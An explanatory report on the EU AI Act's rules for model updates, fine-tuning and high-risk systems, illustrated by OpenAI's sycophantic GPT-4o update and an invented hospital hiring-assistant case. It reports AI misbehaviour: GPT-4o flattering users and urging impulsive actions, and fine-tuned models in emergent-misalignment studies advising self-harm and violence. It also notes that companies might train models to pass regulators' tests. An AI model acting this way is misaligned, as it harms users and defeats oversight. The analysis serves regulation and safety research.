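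Independent experts have given the Commission reasons to doubt companies' accounts. Bot Mutiny reports that in October the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices. The panel was concerned that many incidents might go unreported and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives. OpenAI's missing report on the May incident gives some support to the concern about unreported incidents.

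In their open letter, The Future Society and other organisations called for the EU to verify providers' claims itself and for the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. Uuk, who summarised the letter, has argued elsewhere that information requests alone cannot enforce the Act. The AI Office could partly make up for its staff shortage by appointing outside experts to evaluate models, as Article 92 allows. Their test environments would need to be secure, since one of the year's incidents occurred during testing by the AI Security Institute.

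Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but doubts that it would prevent the next incident. A company can say it has fixed the problem, or shut down one model and switch to another. Pandit told Soares that regulators should state clearly which safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. Under Article 93, the Commission can request such a safeguard for a risk to the whole Union only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The remedy therefore depends on the AI Office's small evaluation unit or the experts it appoints.

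## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what counts as a new model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered users. The model's behaviour changed twice under the same name. Under the AI Act, whether a change produces a new model or a new system can determine who has the legal duties and whether anyone must repeat the original checks. The tests for a new model differ from those for a new high-risk system, and only some depend on behaviour.

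### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company recognised that this could endanger users' mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first report on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

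In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI trained the existing model further, first on ideal answers written by people or other models, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

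The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not report how much each change had contributed.

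The update did well in automated tests of personality and of skills such as maths and coding, and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. But A/B tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so they were likely to favour the same fault. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy.

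Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. The company chose the favourable figures over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this quickly because the model ran on its own servers.

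OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems of personality, deception or hallucination block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

### A provider's own updates

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply in April 2025. Its ban on harmful manipulation did, but that ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It would be hard to apply to the training mistake OpenAI describes.

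Under the current rules, such an update would not create a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, whether before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

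Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes an earlier draft that distinguished "distinct models", which would each have needed their own documentation and risk assessment, from "versions". The final text drops this distinction for the provider's own work. The Commission explains that developers constantly compress, merge and retrain models, which makes it difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins. A provider's duties therefore continue throughout the model's lifecycle, however small an update is. It must keep the documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk.

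If a company today updated a model with systemic risk the way OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025, several of these duties could apply. The Code of Practice requires signatories to reassess a model before releasing a material change to its tendencies. Sycophancy could also be relevant to harmful manipulation, a risk the Code requires signatories to assess, since a chatbot that encourages impulsive decisions can influence many people. But OpenAI expected a subtle change and had no test that would have shown otherwise. A provider in the same position could conclude in good faith that it did not need a new assessment.

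Today's rules would probably be better at catching such an update after release than before it, because they include a duty to monitor a model in use. OpenAI's own monitoring revealed the problem within two days of the full release. The company would also have to report a serious incident if it learned that the flattery had, for example, seriously harmed someone's mental health.

They might not yet apply in full to GPT-4o, because models released before August 2025 have a transition period until August 2027. A model is legally still the same model after its provider trains it further, so an update does not appear to end this period, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

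### When another company modifies the model

In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model someone else developed becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of operations used to train it). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

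Suppose a developer trained a model with 6×10^24 operations. The threshold is then a third of that, or 2×10^24. A company that fine-tunes the model with 5×10^20 operations uses one four-thousandth of the threshold, so it does not become the model's provider.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 100 billion weights, that works out to about 10 trillion tokens for the developer's original training and about 830 million for the company's fine-tuning. To reach the threshold, the company would need to fine-tune the model on more than 3 trillion tokens, far more than a business would normally use to adapt a model.

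If the company cannot estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^23 operations (about 3.3×10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. In the example, the fixed threshold would be 60 times lower than the one based on the original compute, but the fine-tune would still fall well below it.

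A company whose modification of an ordinary model crosses the threshold has duties only for that modification and the data used in it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the company must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and says in its FAQ that companies become providers in this way only "in exceptional circumstances".

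The guidelines don't settle who counts as modifying a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. They suggest that control over the weights may be important. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers might therefore remain responsible for the fine-tuned model as part of the original model's lifecycle, even if the customer chose the training data.

### Small fine-tunes with broad effects

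In 2025 Betley and colleagues published an experiment in which a small fine-tune changed a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers were harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

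*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to the model's general behavior because the researchers did not choose those 48 questions based on the answers they produced.

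Betley and colleagues also trained models on similar flawed code that the user had requested for a security course. These models stayed largely aligned, so the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as its flaws. According to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of the open models Betley's team tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

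If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the same fine-tuning on the 100-billion-weight model above would take about 1.8×10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of the Commission's threshold.

Later experiments have confirmed that narrow training can have broad effects, but the size of the effect varies greatly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Nadaf repeated the insecure-code experiment on a smaller model with 14 billion weights, and only 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment after training on insecure code than on the educational version, but Nadaf's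 results don't show that difference and, if anything, suggest the reverse.

Nadaf's other results suggest why so little training can be enough. The study compared the model's internal activity when it read the same answer attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects and existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Adding this difference to the original model's activity, without any training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Blocking it during a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf tested only one model, but if larger models work the same way, a fine-tune can bring out a harmful character that the model can already imitate, and this may take very little compute.

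### Measuring drift between versions

Domingues and colleagues measured more systematically how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. In a study published in November 2026, they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, producing 104 modified versions. They compared each version with the original on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, so that a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, would not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it.

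For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A shift of zero means no change. A model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would have a shift of 0.5, because its rate of misbehaviour rose by 40 of the 80 percentage points between 20% and 100%.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, had the second-largest shift at 0.306, but overall there was no clear relationship between model size and shift. Ministral's shift may partly reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary skills also fell by almost seven points. Qwen3.8 may have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

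The results depended heavily on which test was used. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original experiment, but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination on the new tests. Among pairs of modified versions with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's launch tests had a similar gap, since good results on other qualities could not show whether the model was sycophantic.

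The study compares released models with versions the researchers deliberately trained on harmful data. It therefore measures how far fine-tuning can shift behaviour, not how often a commercial provider's ordinary updates do so. The researchers trained each version only once and used other AI models to judge the answers, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

### Is compute a fair proxy?

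The Commission chose compute mainly because it is simple. A company can usually estimate it before training starts. Compute also reflects both the number of weights and the amount of training data. A relative threshold treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

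The proxy is reasonable for those two qualities. A company that uses a third of the original compute has probably taught the model a lot and used a lot of data, so it makes sense for it to document its work. A much lower threshold would impose the same paperwork on thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for harmless tasks such as sorting invoices.

Compute is a poor measure of changed behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained control versions for 12 of their 13 datasets, with the same prompts and settings but harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment. Compute was much the same in each pair, so it could not have predicted which version would misbehave, a difference that came from the content of the training.

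The experiments also weaken one of the Commission's reasons for setting the threshold so high. The Commission argues that the duties should move to the company that makes such a large modification because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how it will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can take account of smaller modifications, but few developers would have foreseen that 6,000 examples of insecure code could make a model recommend violence.

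A behavioural threshold would also have problems. Regulators would have to choose the tests, and a fixed set can miss a change, as the original eight questions did. Companies might also train their models to pass those tests. A better solution would be to keep the compute threshold for deciding who documents a model, and expect anyone who fine-tunes a model for public use to compare its behaviour before and after on a broad set of tests. The Act does not generally require this comparison. If a company's small fine-tune makes an ordinary customer-service chatbot hostile, the company is the chatbot's provider, but its main duties under the Act concern transparency.

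### The tests for high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the Act's test for a change depends on its effect, regardless of how much compute it used. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment.

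Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies these rules to everyday updates. The paper is part of a series by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support the series and have an interest in how strictly the EU applies the rules. Schnurr suggests that a change is more likely to be substantial if it adds functions that create new risks, or significantly alters the system's performance, bias or robustness. Retraining, replacing the underlying model, adding tools and loosening filters can each do this. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

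The test applies to one system at a time, so it can miss risks that arise between systems. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to watch for patients who deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets its alarms according to the first one's scores. The provider of the first system then retrains it as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now have a different meaning, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so the hospital depends on the two providers to monitor performance and share information.

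Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it in the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of an exam-scoring system that learns from teachers' corrections might set a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference in error rates between groups of pupils. Changes within these limits need no new assessment, but changes beyond them could require one.

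This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly, so that they can avoid later assessments. But a provider can plan an update without planning all its side effects. OpenAI intended its April 2025 update to make better use of feedback, but the update unintentionally made GPT-4o sycophantic. If a high-risk system changed in a comparable way, the provider could hardly claim to have assessed the result just because it had scheduled the training.

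Article 25 makes another company the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary one a high-risk purpose. The second condition is difficult to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Schnurr gives the example of university teachers who use a chatbot to draft exam questions and model solutions, then grade the papers themselves. The Act lists scoring exams as high-risk, but it is unclear whether drafting the questions and solutions is close enough to scoring to count.

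Agents make the question harder. An agent with access to a university's files might start comparing students' results while carrying out a broader instruction, even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. Article 25 is written for cases where a person or company changes the intended purpose, so it fits this one badly. In June 2026, Schnurr expected forthcoming Commission guidelines to address substantial modification and the division of responsibility between companies.

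Under Article 111, older high-risk systems lose their exemption after a significant change in design. The European Union's AI Omnibus does not define "significant", and its recitals are not entirely consistent. One sentence protects a system as long as its design "remains unchanged", while another ends the protection only after a significant change, which leaves the status of a system with a small design change unclear. Recital 177 of the original Act helps by treating a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But that test depends on what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, and a system released before the rules applied may never have had one. Its provider would be wise to record the system's design and performance before the deadline, so it can later show what has changed.

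### Prompts, tools and memory

Changing a system prompt uses no training compute, so it can never make a company the provider of someone else's model under the one-third criterion. But it can change the model's behaviour within hours. OpenAI used a new prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery before restoring the model's previous version, and prompt changes contributed to Grok's extremist answers. In a high-risk system, a new prompt is a substantial modification if the provider had not planned for it and it affects compliance. For example, deleting an instruction to refer doubtful answers to a teacher could weaken the human oversight that the Act requires for an exam-scoring system. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same prompt would normally have no legal significance. A prompt can also change a system's purpose. A school that instructs a general chatbot to mark final exams becomes the provider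 of a high-risk system, because marking exams is a high-risk use.

Adding a tool also falls outside the compute threshold, but it is more likely than a typical prompt edit to be a substantial modification because it changes what the system can do. If the exam-scoring system used to only suggest a grade and can now enter it in a pupil's record, a mistake may take effect before a teacher sees it. The provider would need a new assessment unless the original one had covered this function. For an older system, the same addition could be a significant design change that ends its exemption under Article 111.

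Stored memory needs two assessments, one of switching the function on and one of the notes that accumulate afterwards. Switching it on is a change by the provider, much like adding a tool. The notes gradually change the system's answers without a further decision by the provider. If this counts as continued learning, Article 43(4) allows it within limits that the provider has assessed in advance. Those limits would have to cover what the system may store and how far the notes may influence its answers. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect. An exam-scoring system with memory could similarly begin to favour pupils whose earlier work it had praised. If the provider had never assessed that possibility, describing the memory function in the documentation would not bring the change within Article 43(4).

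## A hospital's hiring assistant under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover a product from its design to the end of its use. In this invented example, a software firm builds a hiring assistant on a general-purpose AI model that it rents from a large developer. The assistant summarises and scores each job application and ranks the applicants for every vacancy. Applicants who score above a fixed mark go on a shortlist. A public hospital uses the assistant, and its recruiters mostly interview people from the shortlist. The firm is the assistant's provider, the hospital is its deployer, and the developer is the provider of the model.

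The firm releases the assistant in January 2028, shortly after the duties for hiring systems start to apply on 2 December 2027. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, have applied since August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### Why the assistant is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence decisions. An exempt system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment.

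The firm probably could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its assistant only prepares the recruiters' assessment. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission classifies a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are "a primary input for decision-making". Requiring a human to approve each shortlist would not exempt the assistant either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that, under the draft, adding human involvement is not enough for an exemption and the four conditions should be read narrowly.

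The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their performance at work. Scoring applicants by their suitability for a job very likely counts as profiling.

The Commission's draft exempts some recruitment tools, such as those that organise CV information for recruiters to search or schedule interviews. The firm would have a better case for exemption if it removed the scores and ranking and only extracted qualifications and dates. Summaries are harder to classify. A summary that lists an applicant's previous posts is close to the exempt CV tool, but one that describes the applicant as a weak communicator evaluates them.

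### What the firm must do before release

Article 9 requires the firm to repeat a risk management process throughout the assistant's life. The firm identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then takes measures against them, tests the result and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It uses evidence from actual use in the next round. One risk is that the assistant ranks women lower than equally qualified men. One foreseeable misuse is a busy recruiter inviting the top ten applicants without reading any applications.

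The firm must choose its measures and thresholds before it tests. For example, it might require the shortlisting rate for women to be no more than three percentage points below the rate for men with comparable applications. The Act sets no such figure, so the firm has to justify its own.

Article 10 requires the firm to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to examine them for bias. This clearly covers the past applications the firm uses to tune and test its ranking. If most of those were for nursing posts, they would provide little evidence of how the assistant ranks surgeons. It is less clear whether the firm is also responsible for the developer's training data, which the firm has never seen.

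The firm records all this in the technical documentation required by Article 11, which it must keep up to date. The EU's AI Omnibus lets somewhat larger companies use the simplified form of this documentation that was previously reserved for small and medium-sized ones. It also extends simplified quality management from the smallest firms to small and medium-sized ones that have no partner or linked companies.

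Under Article 12, the assistant must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act does not list the entries a hiring tool needs. A useful log would record the vacancy, the applicant's score, whether the applicant was shortlisted, whether a recruiter overrode the result, and the model version, so that people could connect a change in the results to an update.

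Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the assistant effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Rankings make oversight difficult because recruiters focus on the top of the list. A recruiter may find every shortlisted applicant suitable and never see the suitable women further down. The firm could add a random selection of lower-ranked applications to each recruiter's reading.

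Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the assistant's life, and the firm must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. But there is no list of correct rankings to measure the assistant against. The firm could measure how often it agrees with experienced recruiters, but the assistant would then score as more accurate if it copied their prejudices.

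The same article requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes part of its later input. Suppose the assistant keeps learning from the hospital's hiring decisions. If it shortlists fewer women, the hospital hires fewer, and the assistant learns from a record with fewer successful women. The firm could have recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the assistant's scores, and let the assistant learn only from those judgments.

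Finally, the firm carries out a conformity assessment itself, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that can need an outside assessor. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the assistant in an EU database.

### What the hospital must do before first use

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the firm's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before using the assistant, the hospital must inform its workers' representatives and the workers affected, such as nurses who apply for promotion. It must also tell outside applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

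The hospital must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment because it is a public body. *Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires one from bodies governed by public law and private companies that provide public services, for any Annex III use of AI except in critical infrastructure. Other private companies need one only for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. A supermarket chain could therefore use the same hiring assistant without an assessment. A private clinic that treats public patients would probably need one, because it provides a public service and the rule makes no exception for hiring.

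The distinction is easier to justify for public services than for jobs. People often cannot choose another welfare office or public hospital, and public bodies have a special duty to respect fundamental rights. But if an algorithm wrongly rejects a woman for a job, she loses the same opportunity whether the employer is public or private. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer confederation CECU, criticises the assessment's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation in the assessments and effective transparency about them.

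The hospital's assessment has six parts:

- how it will use the assistant in its hiring process
- for how long and how often it will do so
- which groups of people the assistant is likely to affect
- which specific harms those groups could suffer
- how its staff will oversee the assistant
- what it will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

For the fourth part, the hospital relies heavily on what the firm has told it about the assistant's limits. It may also reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one made by the provider, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. The hospital must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules for AI systems, and update any part that later becomes out of date. The Omnibus allows it to refer to or copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

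On 16 November 2026 the AI Office published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, developed with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an automated online tool. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. It also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their own systems. An explanatory notice covers who must make an assessment, when they must make it, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties.

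A common questionnaire would make it easier for authorities to compare hospitals, but it could also encourage standard answers. For example, the hospital could answer a question about oversight with "recruiters review all results", although its recruiters rarely look below the shortlist. A more useful answer would name the person who checks the results and the threshold at which that person must act.

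### The model supplier's update

The hospital starts using the assistant in March 2028 and receives 1,000 applications a month, 600 from women and 400 from men. On 1 May the developer updates its model. The firm changes nothing in its own software, and the mix of vacancies stays the same.

| | Applications per month | Shortlisted in March | Shortlisted in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 600 | 180 (30%) | 132 (22%) |
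| Men | 400 | 124 (31%) | 124 (31%) |
| All | 1,000 | 304 (30.4%) | 256 (25.6%) |

In March, women were 97% as likely as men to reach the shortlist. In May they are 71% as likely, and 48 fewer women make the list. If the assistant gave women and men the same chance, a gap as large as May's would occur by luck about once in 700 months.

Someone looking only at the total might conclude that the assistant has become slightly stricter. Overall accuracy might not reveal the problem either, because the 48 women account for less than 5% of the month's results. The gap is clear only when the figures for women and men are shown separately.

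The hospital can calculate these figures by combining its shortlists with its records of applicants' sex. Article 26 requires it to monitor the assistant according to the firm's instructions, which makes those instructions one of the firm's most important safeguards. The hospital has to compare results for women and men every month if the instructions include that check, but if they cover only technical faults, it could follow them and still miss the gap.

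Under Article 72, the firm has its own duty to carry out post-market monitoring, following a plan that forms part of its technical documentation. At a small hospital with 60 women and 40 men applying each month, May's gap could arise by chance about three times in ten. The firm has better evidence than a single customer because it can combine the results of all its customers and use its logs to connect the change to the new model version. To compare women and men, however, it needs figures from the hospitals or applicants' data that it may lawfully use, so it should arrange this in its contracts with customers.

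Under the original Act, the Commission would have adopted a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This lets each provider adapt its plan to its product, but a provider that waits for the guidance will have only three months before the duties apply.

### What each must do about the gap

The hospital's monthly comparison shows the gap on 1 June, and the hospital informs the firm the next day. If the hospital has reason to believe that the assistant puts applicants' fundamental rights at risk even when used as instructed, it must also inform the market surveillance authority and suspend use. A fall from 30% to 22% for women in one month, with no change for men, gives it good reason to believe this. It can return to reading applications by hand and have recruiters review the applications from women that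 the assistant left out in May. It must keep the logs that it controls for at least six months, which covers the weeks before the update.

The firm first needs to find the cause. It can run May's applications through both the old and the new model. If the old model shortlists 180 of the women and the new one 132, the update is responsible. If both shortlist 132, the applications must have differed. The firm can also change only the names and other signs of sex in an application and see whether the score changes. This would detect a direct preference for men, but might miss a new penalty for career breaks, which affects more women than men.

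Article 20 requires the firm to take corrective action immediately if it has reason to consider that the assistant no longer meets the Act's requirements. The firm can restore the old model, if the developer still offers it, or disable the ranking. It must inform every customer of the action, including hospitals that haven't noticed a problem. If the assistant presents a risk to people's rights, the firm must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. It then has to decide whether the update was a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment before the firm could use the new model again.

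The gap may also be a serious incident. The Act's definition includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring. The figures alone do not prove discrimination, because an employer can sometimes justify a criterion that disadvantages women. But an unexplained effect of a software update would be hard to justify.

Article 73 sets these deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the market surveillance authority:

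| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the firm must report as soon as it establishes that the assistant caused the incident or probably did. A cautious firm would count from the hospital's discovery on 1 June and report by 16 June. If customers in several countries received the same update, the gap could be a widespread infringement, and the firm would have only two days to report. It may send an incomplete report first and add details later.

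Until the firm has informed the authority, it must not change the assistant in a way that could hinder a later investigation of the causes. Yet Article 20 requires it to act immediately. It can meet both requirements by saving the May version, its settings and its logs, notifying the authority and then restoring the old model. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious incidents in September 2025.

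The Omnibus did not amend the articles on risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy, corrective action or deployers' duties, but it changed who receives some incident reports. The developer in this example reports to the national authority because it buys its model from another company. If it had built the hiring assistant on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the national authority.

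Under the Omnibus, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights now request the firm's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They can still ask the firm or the hospital directly where other laws give them that power.

### When the firm cannot see inside the model

A provider must show that its hiring assistant meets the Act's requirements before releasing it, even if the supplier keeps the underlying model secret. The provider does not necessarily need to see the model's weights, however, since even the developer could not detect a preference for men just by reading those billions of numbers.

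The firm's main legal tool is Article 25(4). It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models explicitly to the supplies this covers, and made breaches of the duty punishable by fines. The firm could ask for these terms:

- notice of each update, for example 30 days in advance
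- access to the new version for testing before the switch
- continued access to the old version for several months
- a description of known limitations, including any differences in results between groups
- help with investigating incidents within the Act's deadlines.

The article does not prescribe these terms, and a small firm has little power to negotiate them with a large developer that offers everyone the same contract. The risk of a fine gives the developer a reason to agree to something, but that might be only a vague promise of reasonable assistance, which would satisfy its lawyers without helping the firm in May. The general documentation that developers must give their customers helps, but it cannot show how a model ranks applicants for this hospital.

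The firm can find much of what it needs by testing the model from outside. It could keep a fixed set of several thousand applications, run every new version on them and compare the results for women and men before any hospital uses that version. With its limit of three percentage points, the firm would have blocked the May update if the test set resembled the hospital's applications. It should update the set with new applications from time to time, because a fixed set becomes less like the applications hospitals currently receive.

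The firm can also reduce the model's influence by using it only to extract each applicant's qualifications and experience, then calculating the score with simple rules the firm has written. An update could still make the extraction worse, for example by causing the model to overlook part-time work. But the firm could find such an error by comparing the extracted facts with the CV, whereas it couldn't check an overall score from the model this way.

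Another option is for the firm to download a model's weights and run the model itself. The developer could not then change the model without the firm's knowledge, so the May update would not have reached the hospital. But the firm would have to handle security and improvements itself. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer that lets anyone download its model is supposed to reach an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it.

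If the developer changes its model without notice, offers no old version and refuses to help, the firm should find another supplier, because it could hardly claim to manage the risks of a product built on that model.

### Standards and national authorities

Technical standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the authority presumes that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

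In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available, and the others were still in development.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The firm can use it to organise responsibilities, testing procedures and record-keeping. Following it creates no presumption that the assistant treats women fairly, because the standard concerns the firm's processes rather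 than how the assistant ranks people.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, would help more with the May update. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety throughout a system's life, and gives explicit attention to vulnerable people.

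Standards on fairness involve political choices as well as technical ones. A standard requiring equal shortlisting rates would lead to different tools from one requiring equal rates only among equally qualified applicants. Job applicants are therefore affected by who writes the standards, but they rarely take part in writing them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

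If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, the duties will still apply, and the firm will have to justify its own methods in its documentation. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, and adds deployers' duties under Article 26 to the subjects on which it must issue guidelines.

The warning from members of the European Parliament about Belgium, Austria and Croatia suggests that some national authorities are not ready either. Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance at an AI Board meeting on 18 November 2026. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) called for oversight authorities to have sufficient funding, staff and technical support.

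The incident with the hiring assistant would quickly test that capacity. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives the firm's incident report, and it must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. In that week, its staff would have to read the logs, judge whether the old model is a safe replacement and find out which other employers received the update. No outside body assessed the assistant before release, so this could be its first independent examination.

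## The same hiring assistant under the GDPR

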